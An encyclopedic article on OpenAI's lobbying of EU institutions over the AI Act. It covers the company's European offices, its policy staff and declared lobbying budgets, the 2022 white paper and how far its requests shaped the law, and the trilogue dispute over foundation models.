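# OpenAI's Brussels office and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

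## The AI Act and OpenAI's policy staff in Europe

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has lobbied European Union officials since at least June 2022 over the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk, and it applies to any company that offers them in the EU, wherever it is based. In 2022 OpenAI had no office outside the United States and lobbied through visiting staff. By 2026 it had offices in five European cities, including Brussels, and lobby registrations in Ireland, Germany and the EU.

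### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. A proposal becomes law only if two other institutions agree on the same text: the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from all three institutions then worked out the final wording in closed meetings known as trilogues and reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most duties started later, including the bans in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

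A company that wants to change an EU law like the AI Act has to persuade people in national capitals as well as in Brussels. The Commission and Parliament do most of their work in Brussels, but the Council's position comes from national ministries in capitals such as Dublin, Paris and Berlin. Trilogues are the hardest stage for an outsider to follow because the negotiators publish no running record of who asked for what.

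The finished Act sorts duties into five groups.

| Group | What falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | Nobody may sell or use such systems |
| High-risk systems | AI for recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring or border control; safety parts of regulated products | Risk management, data quality checks, documentation, logging, human oversight, and an assessment before sale |
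| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine; mark synthetic output |
| General-purpose AI models | Models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models; the Act presumes this above 10^25 operations of training compute | All of the above for models, plus evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

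One product can fall into several groups, and the groups have begun to change. Parliament passed amendments on 16 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. They include a ban on selling systems that can produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban does not apply if the supplier has built in adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's summary.

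### Duties on the model or on its use

The Commission's 2021 draft had no category for general-purpose models. The draft based each system's obligations on its intended purpose, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk. Large language models fitted this scheme badly because they answer almost any request and have no single purpose.

A small software firm in Lyon might build a tool that ranks job applicants using an OpenAI model. If the law assigns duties based on the use, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must handle risk management, documentation and assessment, while OpenAI is only its supplier. If the law assigns duties based on the model, OpenAI has duties for every model it releases, however the firm uses it. Lawmakers could also treat the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for recruitment. This would burden OpenAI the most, because customers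 can put one general-purpose model to nearly every high-risk use on the list, and OpenAI would have to meet the high-risk requirements for uses it does not sell or see.

The Council's text of December 2022 leaned towards this last approach. General-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. Providers could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Parliament preferred separate duties for what it called foundation models. OpenAI had argued against the high-risk label in a 2022 white paper, which Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

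The argument for placing obligations on the developer is that it can do things its customers cannot. OpenAI knows what went into the training data, can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and can fix a problem at the source for every customer. The firm in Lyon can do none of this. But OpenAI cannot know how the Lyon tool treats a two-year gap in a CV or whether a person reviews the rejections, and those are the choices that harm an unlucky applicant.

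Under the final Act, OpenAI owes the duties for the model and the Lyon firm owes those for the high-risk system. Article 25 makes a customer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then help the customer with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system may not be changed into a high-risk one. The wording of OpenAI's terms of use can therefore affect whether it has to help.

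OpenAI also sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so the transparency duties apply to it as well, and it would carry the full high-risk duties if it marketed its own recruitment tool. Its large models also fall into the category of models with the heaviest duties. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, which is twice the threshold for that category. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the model rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

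### Dublin first, then Brussels

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in mid-2023 and announced one in Dublin that September, during the AI Act trilogues. *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (Meyer, 2023) reports nine vacancies in Dublin, including a lawyer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a European media relations lead and an Irish policy and partnerships lead. Meyer suspected a political motive because Ireland's government had a seat in the negotiations and Irish ministers had provided warm statements for the announcement. OpenAI said the team would cover operations, trust and safety, sales, security engineering and legal work, and offered to support Ireland's National AI Strategy. One Irish policy post among nine vacancies is weak evidence for Meyer's suspicion, but it hardly refutes it.

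Privacy law gave OpenAI a clearer reason to settle in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals mostly with that state's regulator. A company without one deals with each national authority separately, and OpenAI had already had trouble with the Italian and Spanish authorities. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the move as a way to come under Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had done. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had said in 2023 that Dublin would not be the European headquarters. Even so, OpenAI Ireland Ltd became the direct provider of services to EU users on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*.

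Under the AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models cannot choose its supervisor by basing itself in Ireland or any other member state, because the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises those models for the whole EU. National authorities still police most other AI systems, so Ireland's approach to enforcement matters to companies based there. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) draws on Irish government documents that record a dinner between OpenAI and officials at an industry event in Galway in September 2024 and a formal meeting in early October. OpenAI wanted to make the case for its technology and to learn how Ireland would enforce the Act.

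OpenAI's Brussels office came about a year after its Dublin office. On 9 October 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it would open offices in Paris and Brussels before the end of the year (Davies 2024, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confirms Paris and Brussels offices*). Belga News Agency reported that recruitment had already started and that OpenAI presumably chose Brussels for its EU institutions (*Company behind ChatGPT to open office in Brussels*).

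The company later announced that its Paris office and its first German office, in Munich, had opened. The opening date of the Brussels office is less certain. In October 2025, Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* listed OpenAI among the AI companies that had recently arrived in Brussels. In June 2026, Brussels Signal (2026) included the city among OpenAI's existing bases, alongside Dublin, London, Paris and Munich, with Madrid to follow. The Brussels office therefore opened between October 2024 and June 2026, quite possibly before the autumn of 2025.

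It is also hard to establish when OpenAI first had an employee based in Brussels. The company has advertised for an *EU Policy & Partnerships Manager* in the city, on a hybrid contract within its Global Affairs team, but the advertisement doesn't show that anyone was hired. Meetings in Brussels are weak evidence too, because senior staff fly in. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attended a dinner there on 28 January 2026 with Thomas Zerdick, acting secretary general of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. According to the minutes, the main subject was parental controls for ChatGPT (EDPS, 2026).

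### The policy staff

Sandro Gianella joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe in mid-2023 and led its policy work for Europe and the Middle East. According to the trade press, he later moved to a post in international strategy, and Tom Duff Gordon became head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2026. OpenAI's filing in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), listed six people who lobbied for the company in Germany as of 5 August 2026, including Duff Gordon but not Gianella. The filing gives no job titles for the six, so it does not confirm Duff Gordon's position.

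In October 2024, Davies described Julie Lavet as a recent Paris-based recruit who would lead lobbying in Europe. The Currency called Martin Signoux the policy lead for Europe and reported that both took part in the contacts with Irish officials that autumn. Within about a year and a half, journalists described three people, including Lavet and Signoux, as leading some version of OpenAI's European policy. Reporters often use such titles loosely, and the lobby filings do not show who answered to whom.

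Lavet and Signoux are both on the German list, together with Guido Brinkel, Jakob Kucharczyk and Rafaela Nicolazzi. Olga Nowicka, another member of the European policy staff, is not, but a company only has to name the people who approach German politicians and officials, so someone who deals only with the Commission need not appear. Lavet is also the responsible person in the Irish register. A few people evidently cover several capitals, so adding up the national lists would count them twice.

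### What OpenAI declares about its lobbying

The German figures are the most detailed. German law requires those who lobby the federal parliament and government to register and report their spending in narrow bands. OpenAI Ireland, which first registered in April 2024, declared 1 to 10,000 euros for 2023, 10,001 to 20,000 for 2024 and 180,001 to 190,000 for 2025. Its spending therefore rose at least ninefold from 2024 to 2025. For 2025 the company reported staff effort equal to only 0.25 of a full-time post, so salaries alone probably do not explain the sum. OpenAI also states in the filing that it lobbies partly through hired third parties, which may account for some of the rest.

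In the same filing, OpenAI says it wants Germany to implement the AI Act in a way that keeps the country competitive. It also wants Germany to set up an AI safety institute, for which it offers its experience from abroad.

Ireland's register has no spending figures. Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* (2024) shows that OpenAI registered on 4 November 2024, some weeks after the Galway dinner. Irish law allows this, because lobbyists can register after the four-month period in which they first make contact. Companies then report how often they met officials, in broad ranges. One of OpenAI's later returns lists one virtual meeting and between two and five in-person meetings, including a visit to its San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister.

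OpenAI declares far more lobbying spending in the United States than in Europe. It reported $1 million of federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $2.22 million for the first half, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

The Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions, has more than 17,000 entries, according to Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026). OpenAI is registered under the name of its American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, with the number 672219746759-76. That entry is the proper source for its EU lobbying budget, and the German and American sums are not substitutes. Meta declares the largest EU lobbying budget of any company, at 10 million euros or more, according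 to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study by LobbyControl and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Amazon declares 9 million, Apple 8 million and Microsoft 7 million.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Registration is voluntary in law, the bands are wide, and Meta's top band has no ceiling. LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting and wants a binding register with fines. But when the register's staff investigated its 2025 complaint, changes worth 47.7 million euros followed, of which only about 2.5 million were additions. The rest were reductions and deleted entries, mostly to correct inflated declarations. Declared budgets can therefore be too high or too low, and a small one is not in itself a sign of concealment.

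A declared budget also doesn't show how much was spent on the AI Act. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI met the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, to complain about Google, Microsoft and Apple. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), the company pressed her officials to stop large platforms from locking in customers. Under the register's rules, that meeting counts as lobbying, just as a meeting about general-purpose models would.

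## The 2022 white paper and its disclosure in 2023

### First contacts with the Commission

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. Perrigo obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom of information request. According to the record, OpenAI asked how it could help and wanted the Commission to clarify the Act's risk categories. Its staff were "concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left thinking OpenAI, like the larger technology companies, feared overregulation. The source said the employees had neither explicitly asked for lighter rules nor explained what good rules would look like.

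In September 2022, OpenAI gave Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. It predates ChatGPT, so it mainly covers GPT-3, OpenAI's text model, and DALL-E, its image generator. OpenAI welcomes the Act in the paper, then describes its own controls. Customers reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, so the company could vet them and cut off repeated abuse. OpenAI would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to suggest text for a job advert. In the rest of the paper, OpenAI requests four changes to the drafts then in circulation.

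On 31 March 2023, the day Italy's privacy regulator announced a block on ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to European officials. According to the Commission's record, an employee told them that "learning by operating", meaning releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it, was very important. OpenAI also said that it could instruct the model to refuse to answer questions such as how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had already bypassed such refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks.

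### Altman's European tour

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to criticise the Act publicly in May 2023. On 16 May he had urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Eight days later he was at University College London, on a tour of Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported that Altman had met EU regulators on the tour and had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, chiefly of its high-risk category. Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," and added that there were technical limits to what was possible. He also called the law "not inherently flawed".

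SiliconANGLE (2023) instead linked the remark to the new rules for foundation models that Parliament's lawmakers had just added. Perrigo's account is more detailed on this point. Whether to use the high-risk approach was still open because the Council still favoured it.

Malay Mail (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied on 25 May that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". The next day Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", according to Verdict (2023). His original statement was conditional, and OpenAI took no known step towards leaving. But by raising the possibility of withdrawal while lawmakers were settling the text, he put pressure on them, whether or not he meant to.

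Altman reportedly cancelled a planned visit to Brussels during the tour. OpenAI did not comment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Altman was pushing his agenda in individual countries. He said that some changes to the law were possible but that Altman would not change its general direction (The Decoder (2023)).

### TIME's report and the "final text"

TIME published the white paper on 20 June 2023 with a report by Perrigo, who wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the law. The September 2022 date comes from Perrigo and from OpenAI's statement to him, but the published copy carries a Commission registration date of 11 May 2023.

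The "final text" was in fact Parliament's negotiating position. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, records that Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and then sent it back to committee for talks with the Council. To judge OpenAI's success fairly, we therefore also need to look at the Act that emerged a year later. The table uses the 2024 version of the Act, before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it.

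| OpenAI's request | Draft it addressed | Parliament, June 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default for general-purpose systems | Council draft, June 2022: exempt if the provider rules out high-risk uses, unless it has reason to expect misuse | No high-risk status by default, but duties for every foundation model | No high-risk status by default, but a separate chapter of duties for general-purpose models |
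| No high-risk status for content that could pass as human-made | Parliament committee draft, April 2022: high-risk | Not on the high-risk list; broader labelling rules | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| Safety updates without a new assessment | Commission draft, 2021: new assessment after a "substantial modification" | Narrower definition, no exemption for safety | Narrower definition, no exemption for safety |
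| Exemption for minor uses in education and employment | Commission draft, 2021: every listed use is high-risk | High-risk only if there is a significant risk of harm | Exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does not materially influence decisions |

### General-purpose systems

France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, and its draft of 15 June already contained the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses. A provider would lose that exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

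OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption and wanted to remove the clause on misuse. It argued that any company that studies how people abuse its model will find reasons to expect abuse, so the clause would favour companies that don't study it. This is a good argument, probably the best in the paper. OpenAI proposed to exempt a provider that excludes high-risk uses, periodically assesses the possibility of misuse and takes "reasonable mitigation measures".

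OpenAI accepted the Council's framework and asked for a more secure exemption from it, which was a narrower request than a general plea to leave GPT-3 unregulated. The exemption would still have been generous, because a company that knew of continuing misuse could have kept it as long as it carried out its assessments and took reasonable measures. OpenAI's wording did not specify who would decide what was reasonable.

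Parliament chose a different approach, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, prints beside the Commission's 2021 draft. Every provider of a foundation model would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- examine its data sources for suitability and bias
- achieve appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life
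- write documentation for the firms that build on the model, and keep it for ten years
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Perrigo called the whole list "a smaller handful of requirements", which is fair compared with the full high-risk rules but understates its length. OpenAI could not have avoided these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. It avoided the high-risk label, but Parliament asked for considerably more than the assessments and mitigation that OpenAI had offered.

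The adopted Act, available in AGORA as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also keeps general-purpose models in their own chapter. Negotiators rewrote the duties in that chapter during the trilogues.

### Content that could pass as human-made

In April 2022 the two parliamentary committees in charge of the Act proposed adding some generative systems to the high-risk list. These were systems whose text a reader could mistake for genuine human writing, and systems whose recordings or footage convincingly imitate real people. OpenAI objected that GPT-3 and DALL-E would become high-risk merely because they were "theoretically capable" of such output.

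OpenAI's reading is hard to dispute for GPT-3. A language model mostly produces text that looks human, so the amendment would have covered nearly every use of it, including writing routine emails. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely instead on Article 52 of the draft, which required disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and to amend it if necessary. It suggested that providers could watermark their content or keep the ability to confirm that a given item came from their system.

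Parliament left the item off its high-risk list in June 2023 and strengthened Article 52 instead. It extended the deepfake rule to text and required a clearly visible label that, where possible, named whoever made the content.

Article 50 of the adopted Act, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, corresponds to Article 52 of the 2021 draft. Besides the disclosure duty for chatbots, it contains a technical duty that the draft lacked. According to the European Commission, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026. OpenAI thus got the route it preferred, but with a heavier obligation on providers than in the draft. The marking duty resembles the watermarking that OpenAI had suggested. In *Supporting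 Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (June 2026), the company announced its support for the EU's code of practice on the subject.

### Safety updates

Under the Commission's draft, a high-risk system had to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check required before sale, after every "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected its compliance or its intended purpose. OpenAI feared that this would delay fixes. For example, it said that hate speech changes with new social movements, so a provider may have to update its filters quickly.

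OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety if the provider did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm came to light later, the provider would withdraw the change and have the system reassessed before using the change again. This would give the provider a lot of discretion. For example, a stricter hate speech filter can also block people who quote abuse to report it, and the provider would decide whether that was a risk to their rights.

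Less was at stake here than Perrigo's account suggests. The draft let providers of most listed systems, including those for education and employment, assess themselves, whereas he described a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to it, because it mainly supplied general-purpose systems. It was thinking of high-risk applications that it or its customers might build.

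Lawmakers did not adopt the safety exemption. Parliament redefined a substantial modification as one that the provider had not foreseen or planned in its initial risk assessment, and the adopted Act has a similar definition, tied to the initial conformity assessment. A provider can therefore make regular filter updates without a new assessment if it planned for them in the initial one. An unplanned repair that affects compliance still requires a new assessment, even if there is a good reason for it.

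### Education and employment

The Commission's draft listed AI for "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students" as high-risk. OpenAI worried that this would cover two harmless uses. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and teachers might use it to draft exam questions. In both cases a person would review the text before anyone relied on it.

OpenAI's proposed wording went further than those examples. In its explanation, OpenAI agreed that a system should be high-risk if an employer uses it as "a primary input" for a hiring decision, but its replacement text covered systems "intended to make" decisions about a person's suitability for employment and did not mention inputs. The firm in Lyon could have argued that its tool only ranks applicants and that the recruiter makes the decision. The replacement text also left out AI that allocates tasks to workers,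 which the Commission had listed. OpenAI gave no reason for this omission, which may have been an oversight.

Parliament addressed the concern about job descriptions by replacing "advertising vacancies" with "placing targeted job advertisements". Under its text, a system on the list would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a regulator, which could object within three months. A provider that sold a misclassified system before that deadline would have risked a fine. Parliament also widened other entries to cover software that detects cheating in exams, and systems that "materially influence" decisions on promotion or dismissal as well as those that make them.

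Article 6(3) of the adopted Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
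- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A tool that polishes job descriptions should easily avoid being classed as high-risk. The Lyon firm's tool should count as high-risk because it ranks applicants by their CVs, which is profiling, and the Act always treats systems that profile individuals as high-risk. The Act also kept task allocation on the high-risk list where it depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. OpenAI's two examples are therefore probably not high-risk, but the Act did not adopt its broader wording. The adopted procedure is easier on companies than Parliament's version, since a provider records its own assessment and registers the system without waiting for a regulator to object.

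### Did the white paper change the law?

Perrigo concluded that OpenAI's lobbying "appears to have been a success". Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reviewed the white paper for TIME and said, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, said the exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

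The result suited OpenAI in important respects, but OpenAI did not necessarily cause it, since officials would have heard most of the case against the high-risk label without its seven-page paper. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes heavy lobbying on general-purpose AI by the large technology companies. Brookings (2022), an American research institute, criticised the Council's approach in August 2022 out of concern for open-source developers. That October, the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

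The timing also fits another explanation, because millions of people started using ChatGPT between the white paper and Parliament's vote. This gave lawmakers an obvious reason to regulate the models themselves, and the foundation model category let them do so. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had supported this category, but that does not show that the idea came from OpenAI.

The claim has another weakness. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent the paper to Commission and Council officials, but he found OpenAI's success in Parliament's text. The Council's own position, adopted about three months after it received the paper, kept the clause on expected misuse that OpenAI most wanted to remove. The wording is in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the three institutions' texts. The Council was closer to OpenAI on minor uses, because it exempted systems whose output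 was "purely accessory" to a decision. OpenAI may also have made its case to members of Parliament in other ways.

Copied wording would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence than matching requests. Lawmakers did not adopt OpenAI's three-part exemption for general-purpose systems, its exemption for safety updates or its narrow definition of employment systems. They did adopt disclosure rules instead of a high-risk label, as OpenAI had requested, and they let the Commission remove items from the high-risk list, which OpenAI had supported. But the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, had proposed that power in July 2022, two months before the white paper, so counting it as a success for OpenAI could exaggerate the company's influence.

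The white paper may still have made officials more confident in a choice they already favoured. They had wanted to know what OpenAI thought good regulation looked like, and they received detailed arguments from a company whose technology few of them could have examined closely. Showing that the paper had this effect would require internal drafts or testimony from the people who wrote them.

### The charge of double standards

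Critics also objected to the contrast between OpenAI's public and private positions. Leufer summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". In his view, OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, then refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. Chander said OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used talk of public benefit to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation".

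OpenAI replied that it had provided an overview of its approach to safety in September 2022 "at the request of policymakers in the E.U.", and had drawn on that experience to comment on the draft. It said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its claim that policymakers requested the overview is believable, since the Commission source's complaint about the June meeting suggests that officials wanted more detail. But such a request explains why OpenAI wrote to them and does not answer the criticism of what it asked for.

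Leufer's charge fits some of OpenAI's requests better than others. OpenAI offered to write assessments and mitigation into the law, but only as conditions for escaping stricter duties. It also proposed that the law could require watermarking. Some of its resistance was already public when TIME published, because Altman had attacked the high-risk category in front of reporters four weeks earlier. But the white paper itself had stayed out of public view for nine months.

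Altman's call in Washington for licences does not strictly contradict the white paper either. He wanted licences for the most powerful systems, while OpenAI argued in the paper that its 2020 model GPT-3 did not belong in the high-risk category. A company can sincerely hold both views. It can also profit from both, because large companies can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than newcomers, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out. A licence for the most powerful models would also burden OpenAI's future rivals, whereas a high-risk label in 2022 would have fallen on products OpenAI was already selling.

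## From the final negotiations to signing the Code of Practice, 2023 to 2025

### The dispute over foundation models

Parliament entered the trilogues in June 2023 wanting binding duties for every foundation model. By October the negotiators were discussing tiers instead, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published before the talks ended, lists regular checks by independent auditors among the options for the top tier. The Future Society, a research organisation, expected about ten companies, including OpenAI, to fall into that tier.

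France, Germany and Italy broke with this approach. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Under their plan, developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits, and a European body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, penalties would come only after repeated breaches of the code.

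The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the danger lies in how people use it. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that OpenAI had made the same argument to the EU shortly before releasing ChatGPT. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, under this plan, the Act could cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

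Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the question. Axel Voss, a German member, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament wanted in the Act. Both sides, then, expected developers to document their models, but they disagreed about whether the law should require it and whether anyone could punish a company that didn't comply.

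The Commission drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model". It would require makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) judged that the compromise kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall.

### Two tiers of duties

The Council and the European Parliament reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. They agreed that every foundation model would have to meet transparency duties before release and that "high impact" models would face stricter rules. In the final Act, these two tiers became general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

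The three governments failed to keep the models out of the law, but Parliament gave up much of what it had wanted for ordinary models, including the duty to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights. The independent audits discussed in October did not become mandatory even for the upper tier. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the result a major victory for the developers of the most advanced systems. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded and runs the French start-up Mistral AI, said the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

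The word "victory" fits Mistral better than OpenAI. In the same article, the group wrote that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold for the upper tier. If so, OpenAI was at first the only company with the extra duties, while the European start-ups that had campaigned against regulating models had only the basic ones. OpenAI did gain something compared with Parliament's text, because its smaller models, though not its flagship, escaped the risk duties.

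The Act kept the idea of codes but gave them a different role. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while a provider that stays outside the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The duties apply either way, whereas under the French, German and Italian plan the code would have replaced them. But the Act states the duties in general terms, so a lot depended on the code's contents.

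### Who lobbied in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (86.6 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society groups and one was with researchers.

The group explains its method only for a parallel count of meetings with members of Parliament. From the members' registered meetings, as collected by the transparency project Parltrack by 12 October 2023, it selected those whose title or related field mentioned AI, then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. It presumably treated the Commission's meetings similarly. The Commission count cannot cover all of 2023, because the group published it before the December deal. In a March 2024 article, the group gave 78 per cent for the year without explaining the difference, though later meetings may account for some of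 it. By either figure, companies had far more access than anyone else, but the figures do not measure what officials did with what they heard.

Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 of them with industry. OpenAI, a newcomer among the top lobbyists, had seven. Four took place in March, when members were proposing obligations for general-purpose AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, said OpenAI gave her a presentation on what ChatGPT could do, assured her that it did all it could to make AI safe, and called for "flexibility". Parliament's text could still change then, so these meetings could have mattered more than anything OpenAI did in the autumn.

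The evidence on other companies is much fuller. The table draws on both of Corporate Europe Observatory's articles.

| Company | Documented lobbying in 2023 | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven meetings with members of Parliament; Altman's tour of Europe | "Flexibility" |
| Google | Ten meetings with commissioners or their staff; position papers for national governments | Duties only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses |
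| Microsoft | Position papers for national governments | No references to independent experts; no duties for models that are not on the market |
| Meta | A 134-page document for national governments that reworded dozens of articles | Among other things, no copyright disclosure rule in the Act |
| Mistral AI | A dinner with President Macron; a meeting with the head of the Commission's digital department | Weaker duties for model developers |
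| Aleph Alpha | Twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November | Rules for applications, not for models |

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers by Google and Microsoft through freedom of information requests, including to the Swedish government. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft was already asking negotiators to cover only the most capable models, which shows how well informed it was, since the press first reported the tiered approach on 17 October. The group published no comparable paper by OpenAI, though OpenAI may have written one. Nothing in the group's evidence connects OpenAI to the joint paper of November.

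Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha are more likely to have shaped the three governments' position. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, attributed it to pressure from the two companies. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha's lobby papers contain the argument that the German government later adopted. Stanislas Polu of the French start-up Dust, a guest at the dinner with Macron, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard an announcement based on it from the highest level of government the next. But the French and German governments wanted national AI industries anyway, and may have needed little persuading.

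American companies may have benefited from Mistral's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved, Microsoft, Google and others had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a 15 million euro investment in the company. Green members of Parliament then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. They did not accuse OpenAI, although Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer.

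### From the AI Pact to the Code

Before the Act applied, the Commission invited companies to make voluntary commitments under the EU AI Pact. OpenAI signed the Pact's three core commitments on 25 September 2024, according to the company's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). Signatories agree to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI, map their possible high-risk systems "to the extent feasible" and promote AI literacy among their staff. The commitments are unenforceable, and none of them covers model testing.

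The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mattered much more. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write it, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered identifying systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and reducing them through company governance (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Around 1,000 people and organisations could comment through the plenary and the working groups. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024.

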